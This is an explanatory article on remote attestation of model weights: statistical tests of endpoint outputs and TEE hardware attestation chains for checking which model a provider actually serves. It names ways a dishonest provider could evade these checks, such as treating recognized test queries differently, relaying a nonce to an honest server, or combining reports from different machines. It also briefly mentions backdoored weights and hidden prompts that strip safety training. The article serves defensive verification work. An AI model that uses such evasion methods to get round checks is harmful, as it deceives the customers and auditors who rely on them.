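# Remote Attestation of the Model Weights Behind an AI Endpoint

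## Which model is answering, and why an outsider cannot see it

Remote attestation of model weights refers to techniques that let an outsider check which version of an AI model is running on someone else's computers. The term "remote attestation" comes from hardware security, where a machine sends a distant party signed evidence about the software it has loaded. For an AI model, the evidence must also cover the weights, which are the numbers learned in training that, with the model's architecture, determine how it computes an answer.

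The question arises because most large language models reach their users as a cloud service. Running one takes chips, data and engineers that few organizations have, as *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) points out. A customer sends text to an endpoint, the network address for requests to a named model, and receives text back. The provider is whoever operates the endpoint, whether or not it also trained the model. The verifier is the outsider who wants to check the provider's claim about which model is answering, or the software that checks it on the outsider's behalf.

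### From the question to the answer

A request first reaches a gateway, which identifies the caller, enforces usage limits and content rules, and counts tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for billing. A router then picks the server that will handle the request, and sometimes the model too. The provider may put a system prompt (instructions that the user often cannot read) before the user's question, and an application may add retrieved documents, earlier turns of the conversation or tool output.

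Inference software then takes over. It groups requests from many customers into batches, reuses stored intermediate results when prompts start with the same text, and runs the computation on accelerators, the specialized chips whose memory holds the weights. The result is a probability for every possible next token. A sampling rule picks one, the software appends it to the text, and this repeats until the answer is complete. Filters may inspect the text before the user sees it.

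An outsider sees the answer, its timing, the number of tokens billed and a model name that the provider's software fills in. Some providers also return the probabilities of the chosen tokens. According to Zhou and colleagues, customers can see what the provider served and charged only through this interface. The provider's word is the only direct evidence of the router's choice, the system prompt, whether the whole conversation reached the model, the precision of the weights and the sampling rule. Asking the model its name gives only weak evidence, because a line in the system prompt can change the reply, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) showed with three open models.

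### Why a provider might serve something else

The obvious motive for substituting a model is money. Cai and colleagues give the example of a provider that advertises Llama-3.1-405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, but answers with the 70-billion version or with a copy that stores each weight in fewer bits (quantization). *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds other, less visible ways to save computation: skipping some of the model's layers, cutting off the early part of a long conversation, allowing less hidden reasoning, or returning a stored answer to a similar earlier question. When a provider does any of these in only a small share of its answers, the visible text alone does not reveal it.

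Much substitution can happen without bad intent. When one variant of a model is overloaded, a router may send requests to another. While a provider installs an update server by server, two versions answer under the same name, and a configuration error can have the same effect for longer. An outsider may be unable to distinguish such an error from fraud.

Providers also switch models for safety reasons, and by 2026 this was routine. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, automated classifiers check every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, including files and search results. By default, Anthropic's own apps send requests that look like higher-risk offensive hacking to the older Opus 4.8. The apps then show a notice and a label naming the model that answered, though the label is still the provider's own statement.

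Fortune (2026) reported in June on an earlier safeguard, which restricted Claude Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models. According to Fortune, the system card, Anthropic's technical description of the model, said the restrictions would be "not visible to the user". The model still answered the affected requests, an estimated 0.03% of traffic, but less effectively. Anthropic later apologized and told Fortune that it would make the restriction visible. Nothing in that account implies a second model or altered weights, so every weakened answer might have come with a true statement about the weights.

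Users have the most reason to suspect a substituted model when they buy access through a middleman rather than from the developer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models at a lower price or in regions where the developers do not offer it. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of them, and 11 of the 24 endpoints tested failed a check of the model's identity. A reseller that buys from another reseller may unknowingly pass on someone else's substitution.

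### The claim to be checked

The claim at issue is this: *the weights with fingerprint H produced this answer*.

The fingerprint is a hash, the output of a function that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. A common choice is SHA-256, whose output is 64 characters long. If a toy model has a single weight, saved in a file that contains only the character 4, its SHA-256 hash begins 4b227777. Changing the weight to 5 produces a hash that begins ef2d127d, with no visible relation to the first. The same happens when one weight changes in a file of a trillion, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. However, the hash doesn't show how large a change was. A copy retrained to drop its refusals gets a new hash, and so does a copy with identical weights saved in another file format.

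This is a different standard from the one a customer might write into a contract. Zhou and colleagues define "service integrity" by behavior. Let S(x) be the distribution of complete outputs, hidden reasoning included, that the service produces for a request x, and M\*(x) the distribution that the contracted model would produce under the published sampling settings. The service must satisfy

D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε

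for every x in an agreed workload, where D measures the distance between the two distributions and ε leaves room for harmless numerical differences between machines. A second condition requires the bill to match the tokens used. A well-made quantized copy could meet the behavioral condition and still have the wrong hash. Conversely, the right weights behind a truncated conversation could pass the hash check and break the contract. The weight hash makes for a sharper question, with a yes or no answer, but it covers only one of the things that shape a reply.

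People often confuse claims about a model's weights with claims about privacy, partly because the same hardware serves both. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes integrity, which means that the output is the result of running the stated program on the stated input, from confidentiality, which means that the operator cannot read what passes through. A service can encrypt a user's prompts end to end but run the wrong model, or run the right model but log every word. The dependence is mostly in one direction. Privacy requires some integrity, because a private channel does not protect users if the program receiving their prompts forwards them to a third party.

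The claim also does not imply that the model is safe. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that attestation establishes the identity of code, not its good behavior, and the same is true of weights. A model with a hidden backdoor still has a valid hash. The hash provides information about safety only once someone has tested the weights it identifies.

Finally, evidence that a particular model wrote one answer can be confused with evidence that no other model is in use. A different model may write the next answer, and other models may have handled the same request, such as the classifiers that screen traffic to Opus 5. A provider could run the claimed model on one server for verifiers and send the rest of its traffic to a different model. To rule that out, a customer would need evidence for every response or evidence about the router.

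### Who wants the check, and what they already know

A paying customer knows its own prompts, contract and bill, and wants to know whether the expensive model it chose is the one answering. A researcher sees about as much of the endpoint but has more at stake, because the published results are attributed to a named model. Zhang and colleagues traced shadow APIs to 187 academic papers, and neither the researchers nor their readers can tell whether the model named in such a paper's title produced the data.

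Safety auditors know in detail how a model behaved under test, but they usually cannot link the copy they tested to the copy the public uses. Sometimes it is unclear which model answered even during the test. When evaluators ran Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how evaluators using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had to search its logs to separate the two models' work. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has updated its evaluation software, Inspect, to record which model served each generation when Anthropic's servers perform the switch. Anthropic's programming interface annotates the switched answers, so Inspect presumably relies on the provider's own annotation.

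A regulator may hold documents about a model and have the power to demand more, but current rules give it little to enforce about which model answers. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations, including the EU AI Act, and found none requiring that customers be able to verify which model processed a request.

The developer's own staff can compute the hash whenever they like, but they too can be in an outsider's position. A cloud company may host the model for them, and the developer then needs assurance about machines it does not control. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper on running models on protected hardware, treats the model's owner, the service provider and the end user as parties that need not trust one another. Even when the model runs on the developer's own servers, staff have reason to confirm that the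 version in production is the one they approved.

An outsider's ability to check which model is running depends mainly on whether its weights are open. Anyone can download an open model, compute its hash, and run a reference copy to compare with the endpoint. With a closed model, only the developer and any host it entrusts with a copy can do this. Song notes that the less compute-intensive ways of checking a computation assume a verifier who has the weights, the full text given to the model, and the random seed used in sampling, and that a customer of a closed model has none of these. If the developer publishes H, a customer cannot recompute it. A verifier can still check whether H changes from month to month or matches the one in an auditor's records, provided that something other than the developer's word connects it to the running server.

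### Signatures and hardware reports

A digital signature alone does not supply that connection. The signer uses a private key to produce a code for a piece of data, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that data. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) describes a prototype in which a developer hashes a finished weight file with SHA-256 and signs the hash. The server checks both before loading the file, and stops if either check fails. This protects an honest operator against a corrupted or swapped file. An outsider can confirm from the signature that the developer approved a file with hash H, but cannot tell which weights are in the accelerators' memory.

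*AEX* (2026) proposes an addition to existing endpoints that uses a signature to bind each response to its request. Song objects to signed receipts because the signer is the party under suspicion. I think Song is right that a signed receipt can't prove which model answered, but slightly underrates the value of receipts, because a provider that signs a false one leaves evidence against itself.

The objection holds as far as proof goes, though a provider that signs a false receipt has at least left evidence against itself.

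Hardware can do the signing instead of the provider. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates running code from the rest of the machine, so even the machine's operator cannot read or alter it. As software loads into the TEE, the hardware records a measurement, which is a hash of that software or its configuration. On request, the chip issues an attestation report, which lists the measurements and is signed with a key that the operator cannot extract. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with the values it expects. It can also send a fresh random number to be included in the report, so that the provider cannot replay an old report. The chain of signatures ends in a root of trust, which is a key and the party behind it, usually the chip maker. The verifier has to accept both without further proof.

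A measurement of the software does not by itself identify the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic program inside the TEE that can load many models, and its measurement is the same whichever one it loads. *Attestable Audit* (2026) outlines a way to identify a closed-weight model without revealing its weights. The hardware measures the open-source server software, which then hashes the weights it has loaded and binds the hash into the attestation evidence. Because the verifier has read the code that computed the hash, it can accept the result.

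A verifier can use three kinds of evidence: hardware reports, tests of outputs, and mathematical checks. Tests of outputs statistically compare an endpoint's answers with those of a reference copy or with its own past answers. In a mathematical check, either a verifier who holds the weights repeats part of the computation, or the provider supplies a cryptographic proof that its computation is consistent with weights it committed to earlier. Among the 50 defenses that Zhou and colleagues evaluated, the only one that a customer can run alone to check the served model is a statistical test of outputs, and every hardware or cryptographic mechanism against a dishonest provider needs that provider's cooperation.

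## Testing an endpoint by its answers

A statistical test of outputs needs only ordinary answers from the provider, at the ordinary price. The tester sends prompts, collects the replies and works out whether the claimed model could plausibly have written them. One reply is not enough because, with random sampling, the same model words its answer to a question differently each time, and two models will sometimes write the same sentence. Models differ in how often they give each answer, so the tester has to compare distributions of answers, with enough samples to tell a real difference from chance.

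Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for such a comparison. Auditors who track endpoints by benchmark usually ask short questions and use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely token. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out in *Model Equality Testing* that this checks only the peak of each distribution, while many users sample from all of it.

### The hypothesis under test

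Gao and colleagues also gave the problem the form that later work has mostly kept. The tester chooses a set of prompts. For a prompt x, let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference model answers y, and Q(y | x) the probability that the endpoint does. The null hypothesis is

H₀: P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every answer y and every prompt x in the set,

and the alternative is that the two differ somewhere. The tester rejects H₀ only when the samples would be very unlikely if it were true. The significance level α, often 5%, is the rate of false alarms the tester will accept. The power of the test is the probability that it flags an endpoint whose distribution really does differ. A pass means much less than a rejection, because a test with too little data passes almost everything.

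The reference can be a local copy of published weights or the same endpoint a month ago.

The main obstacle is the number of possible answers. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so each prompt has about 10²⁵⁵ possible 50-token answers. In a sample of a few hundred, the tester may never see the same answer twice, which makes counting how often each one occurs useless. The tester therefore needs a way to measure how similar two different answers are.

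### Maximum mean discrepancy

Gao and colleagues use a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It depends on a kernel k, a function that scores how alike two answers are:

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two answers from the reference, z and z′ are two answers from the endpoint to the same prompt, and E is the average over many such pairs. If both sources have the same distribution, answers from different sources are on average as similar as answers from the same source, and the three terms cancel. The kernel that worked best is related to the Hamming distance and counts the positions at which two answers have the same token.

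Suppose the reference answers a prompt with "the cat sat down" and "the cat sat still", and the endpoint answers with "a cat lay down" and "a cat lay still". The two reference answers agree in three of four positions, and so do the two endpoint answers. The four pairs of one reference answer and one endpoint answer agree in 2, 1, 1 and 2 positions, an average of 1.5. The estimated MMD is 3 + 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 3.

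The tester can use a permutation test to check whether an MMD of 3 is unusually large. If H₀ is true, the labels "reference" and "endpoint" are interchangeable, so the tester shuffles them and computes the MMD again. Four answers can be split into two pairs in only three ways, and the other two ways give 0 and −3. The real labels gave the largest of the three values, which would happen by chance one time in three, so the p-value is 1/3 and the tester cannot reject H₀. With hundreds of answers, the tester draws about a thousand random shuffles, and a real difference is much easier to detect.

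The kernel is fast, but it misses some differences. Suppose one model says "yes sir" or "no madam", and another says "yes madam" or "no sir", with each answer given half the time. Both models have the same token frequencies at each position, so their MMD is zero. Gao and colleagues accept this because quantization, fine-tuning (further training) and watermarking (a hidden statistical mark in the text) usually change those frequencies.

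In simulations, each test used 25 prompts from Wikipedia and 10 answers per prompt from each side, at a 5% significance level. The test's median power was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models, but it was much weaker at telling 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning of Llama-3 8B more than half the time after only 42 training steps. A harder version of the test, which compared characters instead of tokens, always detected a swap between two of 13 models, except within the Llama family, where power was about 75% for pairs such as Llama-3.1 8B and 70B.

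Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them failed. Each test cost at most a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and the output of its Llama-3 8B differed from that of Meta's weights about as much as the output of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. A wrong sampling setting could have the same effect, so this does not establish that Perplexity swapped the model. The samples suggested that Perplexity's text was less varied than the original model's, which fits either explanation. Percy Liang, one of the three authors, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The authors disclosed this and said they had shared nothing with the tested providers before publication.

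### Small and partial substitutions

The Berkeley study by Cai and colleagues examined harder cases, in which the provider changes the model less or cheats less often. Classifiers built to tell a quantized model's answers from the original's were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Storing the weights in FP8, an 8-bit number format, left benchmark scores almost unchanged. When a substitute wrote only 20% of the answers, the power of the MMD test fell to about its significance level, meaning it flagged a dishonest provider about as often as an honest one.

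The formula for the MMD explains most of this drop. If a provider answers a share ρ of requests with a substitute A, the endpoint's distribution is (1 − ρ)P + ρA. Because the MMD is a squared distance, its value for this mixture is ρ² times its value for A alone. At 20% substitution, the MMD falls to 4% of its value for A alone, and the tester needs roughly 25 times as many answers to detect the substitution. At 10%, the MMD falls to 1%.

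Even with greedy decoding, which turns off random sampling, the same weights can return different text, so a mismatch does not prove substitution and testers still need statistics. Cai and colleagues found that greedy outputs from different services never matched exactly. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers changes the last digits of the sum, and that order depends on the chip, the software and the other requests in the batch. Occasionally, a tiny difference changes which token ranks highest, and the rest of the answer then diverges. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes the effect in commercial services. *DiFR* (2025), which presents a method for verifiers who hold the weights and recompute the answers, cites an experiment in which 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt on the same software gave 80 different outputs.

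### How far log-probabilities help

Some endpoints return token probabilities, usually as logarithms (log-probabilities) and with a few alternatives for each token. These carry far more information per request than the text. In the first version of the Berkeley study, from April 2025, Cai and colleagues were fairly hopeful about them. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference that year, they conclude that variation between runs in production prevents such methods from working. They call software-only checks "fundamentally unreliable" and recommend trusted hardware, whose overhead they also measured.

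*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports a better result on a narrower task. Its test repeatedly requests a single token from an endpoint, averages each token's log-probability, and compares the averages with earlier ones from the same endpoint. The individual values vary, but the averages are steady enough to reveal small changes in the model at low cost.

The two results are probably compatible. When a tester compares an endpoint with its own past, the chips and software are usually the same, so most of the noise averages out. A reference copy on other machines may differ from an honest endpoint by a constant amount, which more samples won't remove. A more basic limit is that only 23% of the endpoints the study could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many hosts, returned log-probabilities.

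Log-probabilities can also reveal the number format of the final scores from which a model's probabilities are computed, without any reference copy. Each format can represent only certain values, so Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, search for a constant that, when added to the 20 reported values, makes them all representable in a given format. From one request they could tell 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit formats apart, and they found that GPT-4 computed its final scores in 32 bits and GPT-4o in 16. The method works on closed models, but it does not establish the format of the weights, because a provider could store weights in 8 bits and still compute the final scores in 32.

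### Ranking each answer

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that gets more information from the text alone by using the reference copy to generate most of the answers and score all of them. For each prompt, the tester collects one answer from the endpoint and 100 from the local copy. Each answer's score is the average logarithm of its token ranks, where the copy's most likely token at a position has rank 1, the next most likely has rank 2, and so on. An answer with many unlikely tokens therefore scores high.

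If the endpoint's answer scores higher than 73 of the 100 local answers, its percentile is 0.73. When the endpoint and the local machine run the same model, every percentile is equally likely, so the values from 100 prompts spread evenly between 0 and 1. A different model tends to produce percentiles that cluster in one part of the range. The standard Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the percentiles depart from an even spread.

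This design needs only one request per prompt, and the prompts can be ordinary user messages, whereas the MMD test repeats each prompt many times. The difference matters because a provider that recognizes test queries can treat them differently from its other traffic.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of substituted answers from 0 to 100% and averaged each test's power over that range. The rank test averaged between 0.39 and 0.64 against 4-bit copies of three small models, ahead of MMD each time, though only barely for Llama. It averaged 0.049 against an 8-bit copy of Gemma-2-9B, about the same as the 0.05 expected from flagging endpoints at random with α at 5%, and the other methods did no better. Hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety training were much easier to detect, with averages of about 0.86 to 0.90, even though they did not change the weights.

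### Honest hosts that differ

Zhu and colleagues also found that small differences unrelated to the weights can trigger these tests, which makes them hard to use in practice. The MMD test flagged Hugging Face's endpoint for a Mistral model in every trial. They traced this to the service leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. Once they restored the space, the rate fell to 21%. The test also flagged the same model running on a different Nvidia chip in 8% to 14% of trials, above the intended false-alarm rate of 5%.

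Hosts also deliberately change how a model generates text. They choose a temperature (a setting that makes the choice of tokens more or less random), cut off unlikely tokens, penalize repetition or add a default system prompt, often without documenting it. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* notes that two programs serving identical weights can also produce meaningfully different distributions. In these cases, H₀ is false even though the host is honest. A test sensitive enough to detect a slightly cheaper model can also detect a repetition penalty, and more data makes the test more likely to reject an honest host, because the difference is real.

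The usual remedy is a composite null hypothesis, under which an endpoint passes if its answers match *any* configuration on a list of legitimate ones. Gao and colleagues listed 32-bit and 16-bit weights, and flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from both. Each addition to the list prevents some false alarms but makes a substituted model more likely to pass.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a test based on the premise that a host's settings shift all of its answers a little, while partial substitution leaves most answers unchanged and makes a few odd.

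The tester first runs each returned answer through a local copy of the claimed model and records the surprisal of each token, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of about 0.7, and one with probability 1/1000 about 6.9. The score of a whole answer is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

where sₜ is the surprisal of the token at position t, Hₜ the surprisal that the model would produce there on average, and σₜ² its variance. An answer that the model might well have written has a z near 0. A z above 3 marks an answer that the model would rarely write.

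Next, the tester finds the temperature at which the batch's z scores add up to roughly zero. If the host runs the model at a higher temperature than expected, every answer looks slightly too surprising, and this step removes that shift. Finally, the tester counts the answers that still have a z score above 3 and flags the endpoint if the count exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the tester generates answers locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, finds the count that an honest host would seldom exceed under each one, and takes the highest of these counts.

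If a tester sends 200 requests to a provider that substitutes 10% of its answers, about 20 replies will come from the substitute model, though by chance the number will usually lie between 12 and 28. To catch the provider, the tester needs at least 8 odd answers, meaning answers with a z above 3, because the threshold for short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, one of the two models in the study, was 7. The threshold is that high because the penalties and system prompts of honest providers also produce odd answers. If z followed a bell curve exactly, 200 honest answers would include an average of 0.3 odd ones, and a threshold of 1 would be enough. If 80% of the substituted answers are odd, the tester will see 16 on average and catch the provider about 99% of the time. If 40% are odd, the chance is slightly better than even, and if 25% are, it is about 13%. The share depends on how closely the substitute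 resembles the claimed model.

Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 responses, from honest endpoints and from substitutes. On the 26 endpoints they classed as honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 0.069. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings:

| Claimed model | Substitute | Power, short answers | Power, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
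| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The weak results all involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. When its developer's own platform served it and it gave long answers, the test almost never detected it, even with 400 requests and 25% substitution. This kind of substitution could easily happen by accident during an update.

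Under the same list of legitimate configurations, Mei and colleagues' adapted versions of the MMD and rank tests had no power against 10% substitution. They were evaluating rivals to their own method, which may have biased the results, and their main comparison gave the MMD test only two answers per prompt. However, in a separate check on Qwen with the original ten answers per prompt, the MMD test also failed to detect substitution, even at 25%.

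The power figures come from simulations of a dishonest provider, in which Mei and colleagues mixed real answers from the substitute with answers they generated themselves from the claimed model at default settings. The figures could differ for a real provider that substitutes some answers and applies unusual penalties to the rest.

The results also depend on which configurations are on the list of legitimate ones. When Mei and colleagues removed the five configurations with penalties, the false-alarm rate on short Qwen answers rose to 0.269 at one endpoint, which belonged to Qwen's own developer. An endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of tests with short answers and 99% with long ones. Three Qwen endpoints with 4-bit weights passed almost every time, partly because the list included 4-bit copies. Customers have to decide which differences to tolerate, and one who regards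 4-bit weights as a breach of contract would have to take them off the list.

Instead of using a list, a tester could accept any endpoint within a distance ε of the reference, much as in the contract standard of Zhou and colleagues. But measuring a distance takes far more data than detecting a difference. For answers of n tokens with at most K plausible choices at each step, the method in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* needs on the order of n²K/ε² queries if the tester sees only text, and n/ε² if the endpoint returns the model's full scores. With n = 50, K = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 25 million queries with text only and 5,000 with full scores, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

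### Closed weights

The rank test and API-TAIL both score answers with the claimed model's own probabilities, so an outsider cannot use them on a closed model. The MMD test needs only samples, which an outsider can get from the developer's official endpoint.

Comparing answers is a reasonable way to check a reseller. Zhang and colleagues compared three of the shadow APIs they studied with the official endpoints on four sets of questions. At one service, the answers sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed detectably from OpenAI's on both mathematics and science questions. The researchers warn that passing the test would not certify a service, since it covers only the sampled answers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) extends the approach to 16 models, including Claude and GPT models. Its method builds a fingerprint of each model from a reference endpoint and estimates what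 share of the answers came from a substitute.

The official endpoint is not a reliable reference when the developer itself is under suspicion. If Anthropic or OpenAI answered some requests with a smaller model, the reference samples would contain the same substitution, and the comparison would not reveal it. An outsider can still compare the official endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones. This would reveal a change, but the cause might be a new system prompt or a software update, and a developer that had served the wrong model from the first day would pass every time.

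## How hardware can vouch for the weights it has loaded

In hardware attestation, the server itself supplies evidence that the verifier can check before sending any prompts, so no trustworthy reference copy is needed. Suppose a provider claims to serve a model with 70 billion weights. At 16 bits each, the weights fill 140 GB of files, which the provider keeps on disk and loads into the memory of one or more GPUs, the most common type of accelerator. The verifier needs signed evidence linking the chips in that server to those 140 GB of weights.

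### The parties to an attestation

*RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the usual terms. The server, called the *Attester*, produces *Evidence*, a set of claims about its own state. A *Verifier* checks the Evidence against a policy, and a *Relying Party* uses the result to make a decision, such as whether to send a confidential prompt. An *Endorser*, usually the manufacturer, vouches that the device measures itself correctly and protects its signing key. A *Reference Value Provider* publishes the measurements the Verifier should expect.

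A customer whose own software does the checking is both Verifier and Relying Party. Customers can also leave the checking to a service. In the "background-check" arrangement, the customer forwards the Evidence to the service and gets back a verdict. In the "passport" arrangement, the server gets a signed verdict from the service in advance and shows it to its customers. In both cases, the customer avoids handling each chip maker's formats but must also trust the service.

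For a model endpoint, chip makers supply the reference values for firmware and drivers, the inference software's developers supply those for their code, and the model developer or an auditor supplies those for the weights. If the provider is the only source of the expected weight hash and nobody else can recompute it, a match shows only that the provider is consistent.

### From the chip's key to the running software

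*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the chain of evidence in Nvidia's H100 GPU, partly from patents and intercepted messages because Nvidia leaves many details undocumented. The chain begins in the factory, where the manufacturer burns a unique, permanent Device Identity Key into each GPU. Apparently only one security processor inside the GPU can use this key. That processor signs attestation reports with a separate attestation key, derived from identities embedded in the silicon.

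A chain of certificates accompanies the report. Each certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder, and the chain runs from the manufacturer's root key to the attestation key of this one GPU. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the verifier checks the chain and asks an Nvidia service whether any of the certificates has been revoked. CPUs have similar chains. Tinfoil, a company that runs open models in TEEs, builds AMD's root certificate into its client software and checks the CPU's certificates against it.

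A valid chain shows that a genuine chip signed the report. To learn what the chip was running, the verifier needs the measurements.

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP can run a whole virtual machine (a computer simulated in software, with its own operating system) as a TEE. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so the provider's host software can start and stop the machine but cannot read its memory. In Tinfoil's design, the measurements begin with the firmware, which is the first code to run, and also cover the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the kernel's command line (the settings it receives at startup).

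Each stage generally measures the next before starting it. For example, the firmware measures the kernel and stores the result where the kernel can't alter it. If the kernel measured itself instead, a modified kernel could supply the hash of the original.

TDX keeps the later measurements in registers that software can extend but not overwrite. If a register holds the value R and the next component has the hash m, the new value is

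R′ = SHA-384(R ‖ m)

where ‖ means joining two strings and SHA-384 is a hash function like SHA-256 with a longer output. The final value depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded. A provider that loads a different kernel therefore has no practical way to arrive at the expected value. SEV-SNP instead has a single measurement of the virtual machine's initial memory. To cover the kernel and its command line, the builder places their hashes in that memory, and the firmware stops if what it is about to start does not match.

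*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia, lists the contents of a TDX report. One 48-byte field holds a measurement of the virtual machine's initial contents, four more hold the extendable registers, and another holds a measurement of Intel's own TDX software. Software inside the virtual machine can also put any data in a 64-byte field, such as a random number or the hash of a public key. The CPU signs all the fields together, which ties that data to the measurements of the software that supplied it.

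A verifier must also check whether debug mode is on, because it lets the host read the virtual machine's memory. This setting has its own field, separate from the hashes, so a virtual machine could have all the right hashes without being isolated from the host.

### Adding the GPU

The CPU's report covers the virtual machine, but the weights end up in the memory of the GPU, which does most of the computation, so the GPU produces its own report. This report shows that the chip is genuine and runs in confidential mode, in which the GPU protects its memory from the host and encrypts its traffic with the virtual machine. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a verifier's result includes the GPU's driver and firmware versions and whether the measurements match NVIDIA's published values.

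The sample results that Intel (2026) publishes for its attestation service have no field describing the contents of the GPU's memory. The GPU therefore gives no evidence about which weights it holds, so that evidence has to come from the software that loads them, which runs in the virtual machine.

Intel also warns that a GPU report alone is not enough, because the GPU relies on the CPU's TEE to manage the data and computations sent to it. Gu and colleagues explain that at startup, the driver in the virtual machine and a processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive the keys that protect the traffic between them. If that driver ran outside a TEE, the provider could read the secret and send the GPU any weights it liked.

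A verifier with a valid CPU report and a valid GPU report must still find out whether the two chips work together. A dishonest provider could take the CPU report from one server and the GPU report from another, and both signatures would be genuine. Designers have tried several ways of binding the reports:

- *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) puts the GPU's report into the TDX field for custom data, presumably as a hash, since the field holds only 64 bytes.
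- Tinfoil's virtual machine checks the GPU's report during boot and stops if the check fails. The CPU's measurement covers the checking code, so a client that verifies the CPU report indirectly verifies the GPU as well.
- Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad (2026), in *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation*, propose that one chip in the server sign a list with a hash of every other device's evidence.

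Each of these approaches depends on something besides the GPU's signature. When software in the virtual machine chooses which GPU report to include, the verifier has to know what that software is before relying on its choice. Tinfoil's approach seems the easiest to reason about, because the virtual machine that checks the GPU also sends it the weights. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their format doesn't show which physical slot a device occupies or rule out that someone is relaying its messages from elsewhere.

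The draft by Kostal and colleagues has an optional field that records whether all the components are "provably bound to each other". The field can be true, false or unknown, and a verifier that needs the binding should treat a missing value as unknown.

The 140 GB model does not fit into the 80 GB of memory on one of the H100s that Gu and colleagues tested. The provider has to spread it over at least two GPUs, and the evidence has to cover all of them and the links between them. Gu and colleagues could test only one GPU at a time, because confidential mode on their server did not support several. Intel's service now accepts reports from up to eight GPUs in one request. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that uses the generation of GPUs after the H100 and also encrypts the direct links between them. However, the draft by Kostal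 and colleagues still assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over such links, so its trust model does not appear to cover an AI model that depends on those links.

### The challenge, the reference values and the connection

When several devices are involved, Sun and colleagues require each one to sign the same nonce, a fresh random number from the verifier. Otherwise a provider could combine a current report from the CPU with an outdated one from a GPU.

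A nonce shows that the signature is recent, but not that the measurements are. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device may have recorded the values long before signing them, for example at boot, and that its state may change immediately afterward. Kostal and colleagues therefore treat a result as valid only for the moment of collection, and their trust model requires the system to block later hardware changes, such as adding a GPU. A customer that keeps a connection open for days needs to repeat the check.

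The verifier then compares the measurements with the reference values. Nvidia publishes these in signed files, one for each driver or firmware release. IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* gives a driver's file an identifier such as NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05. The GPU's report includes the versions the GPU is running, and the verifier downloads the corresponding files.

This comparison involves some judgment, since the verifier's policy determines which old versions to accept. An illustrative result in the draft by Kostal and colleagues has the overall status "affirming", although the CPU entry reads "OutOfDate" and lists two Intel security advisories. A customer who reads only the overall status could therefore miss a known weakness.

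Even a fresh report that matches every reference value does not show where the prompts go. A dishonest server could forward the nonce to an honest one, return the honest server's report, and then answer the prompts with a smaller model.

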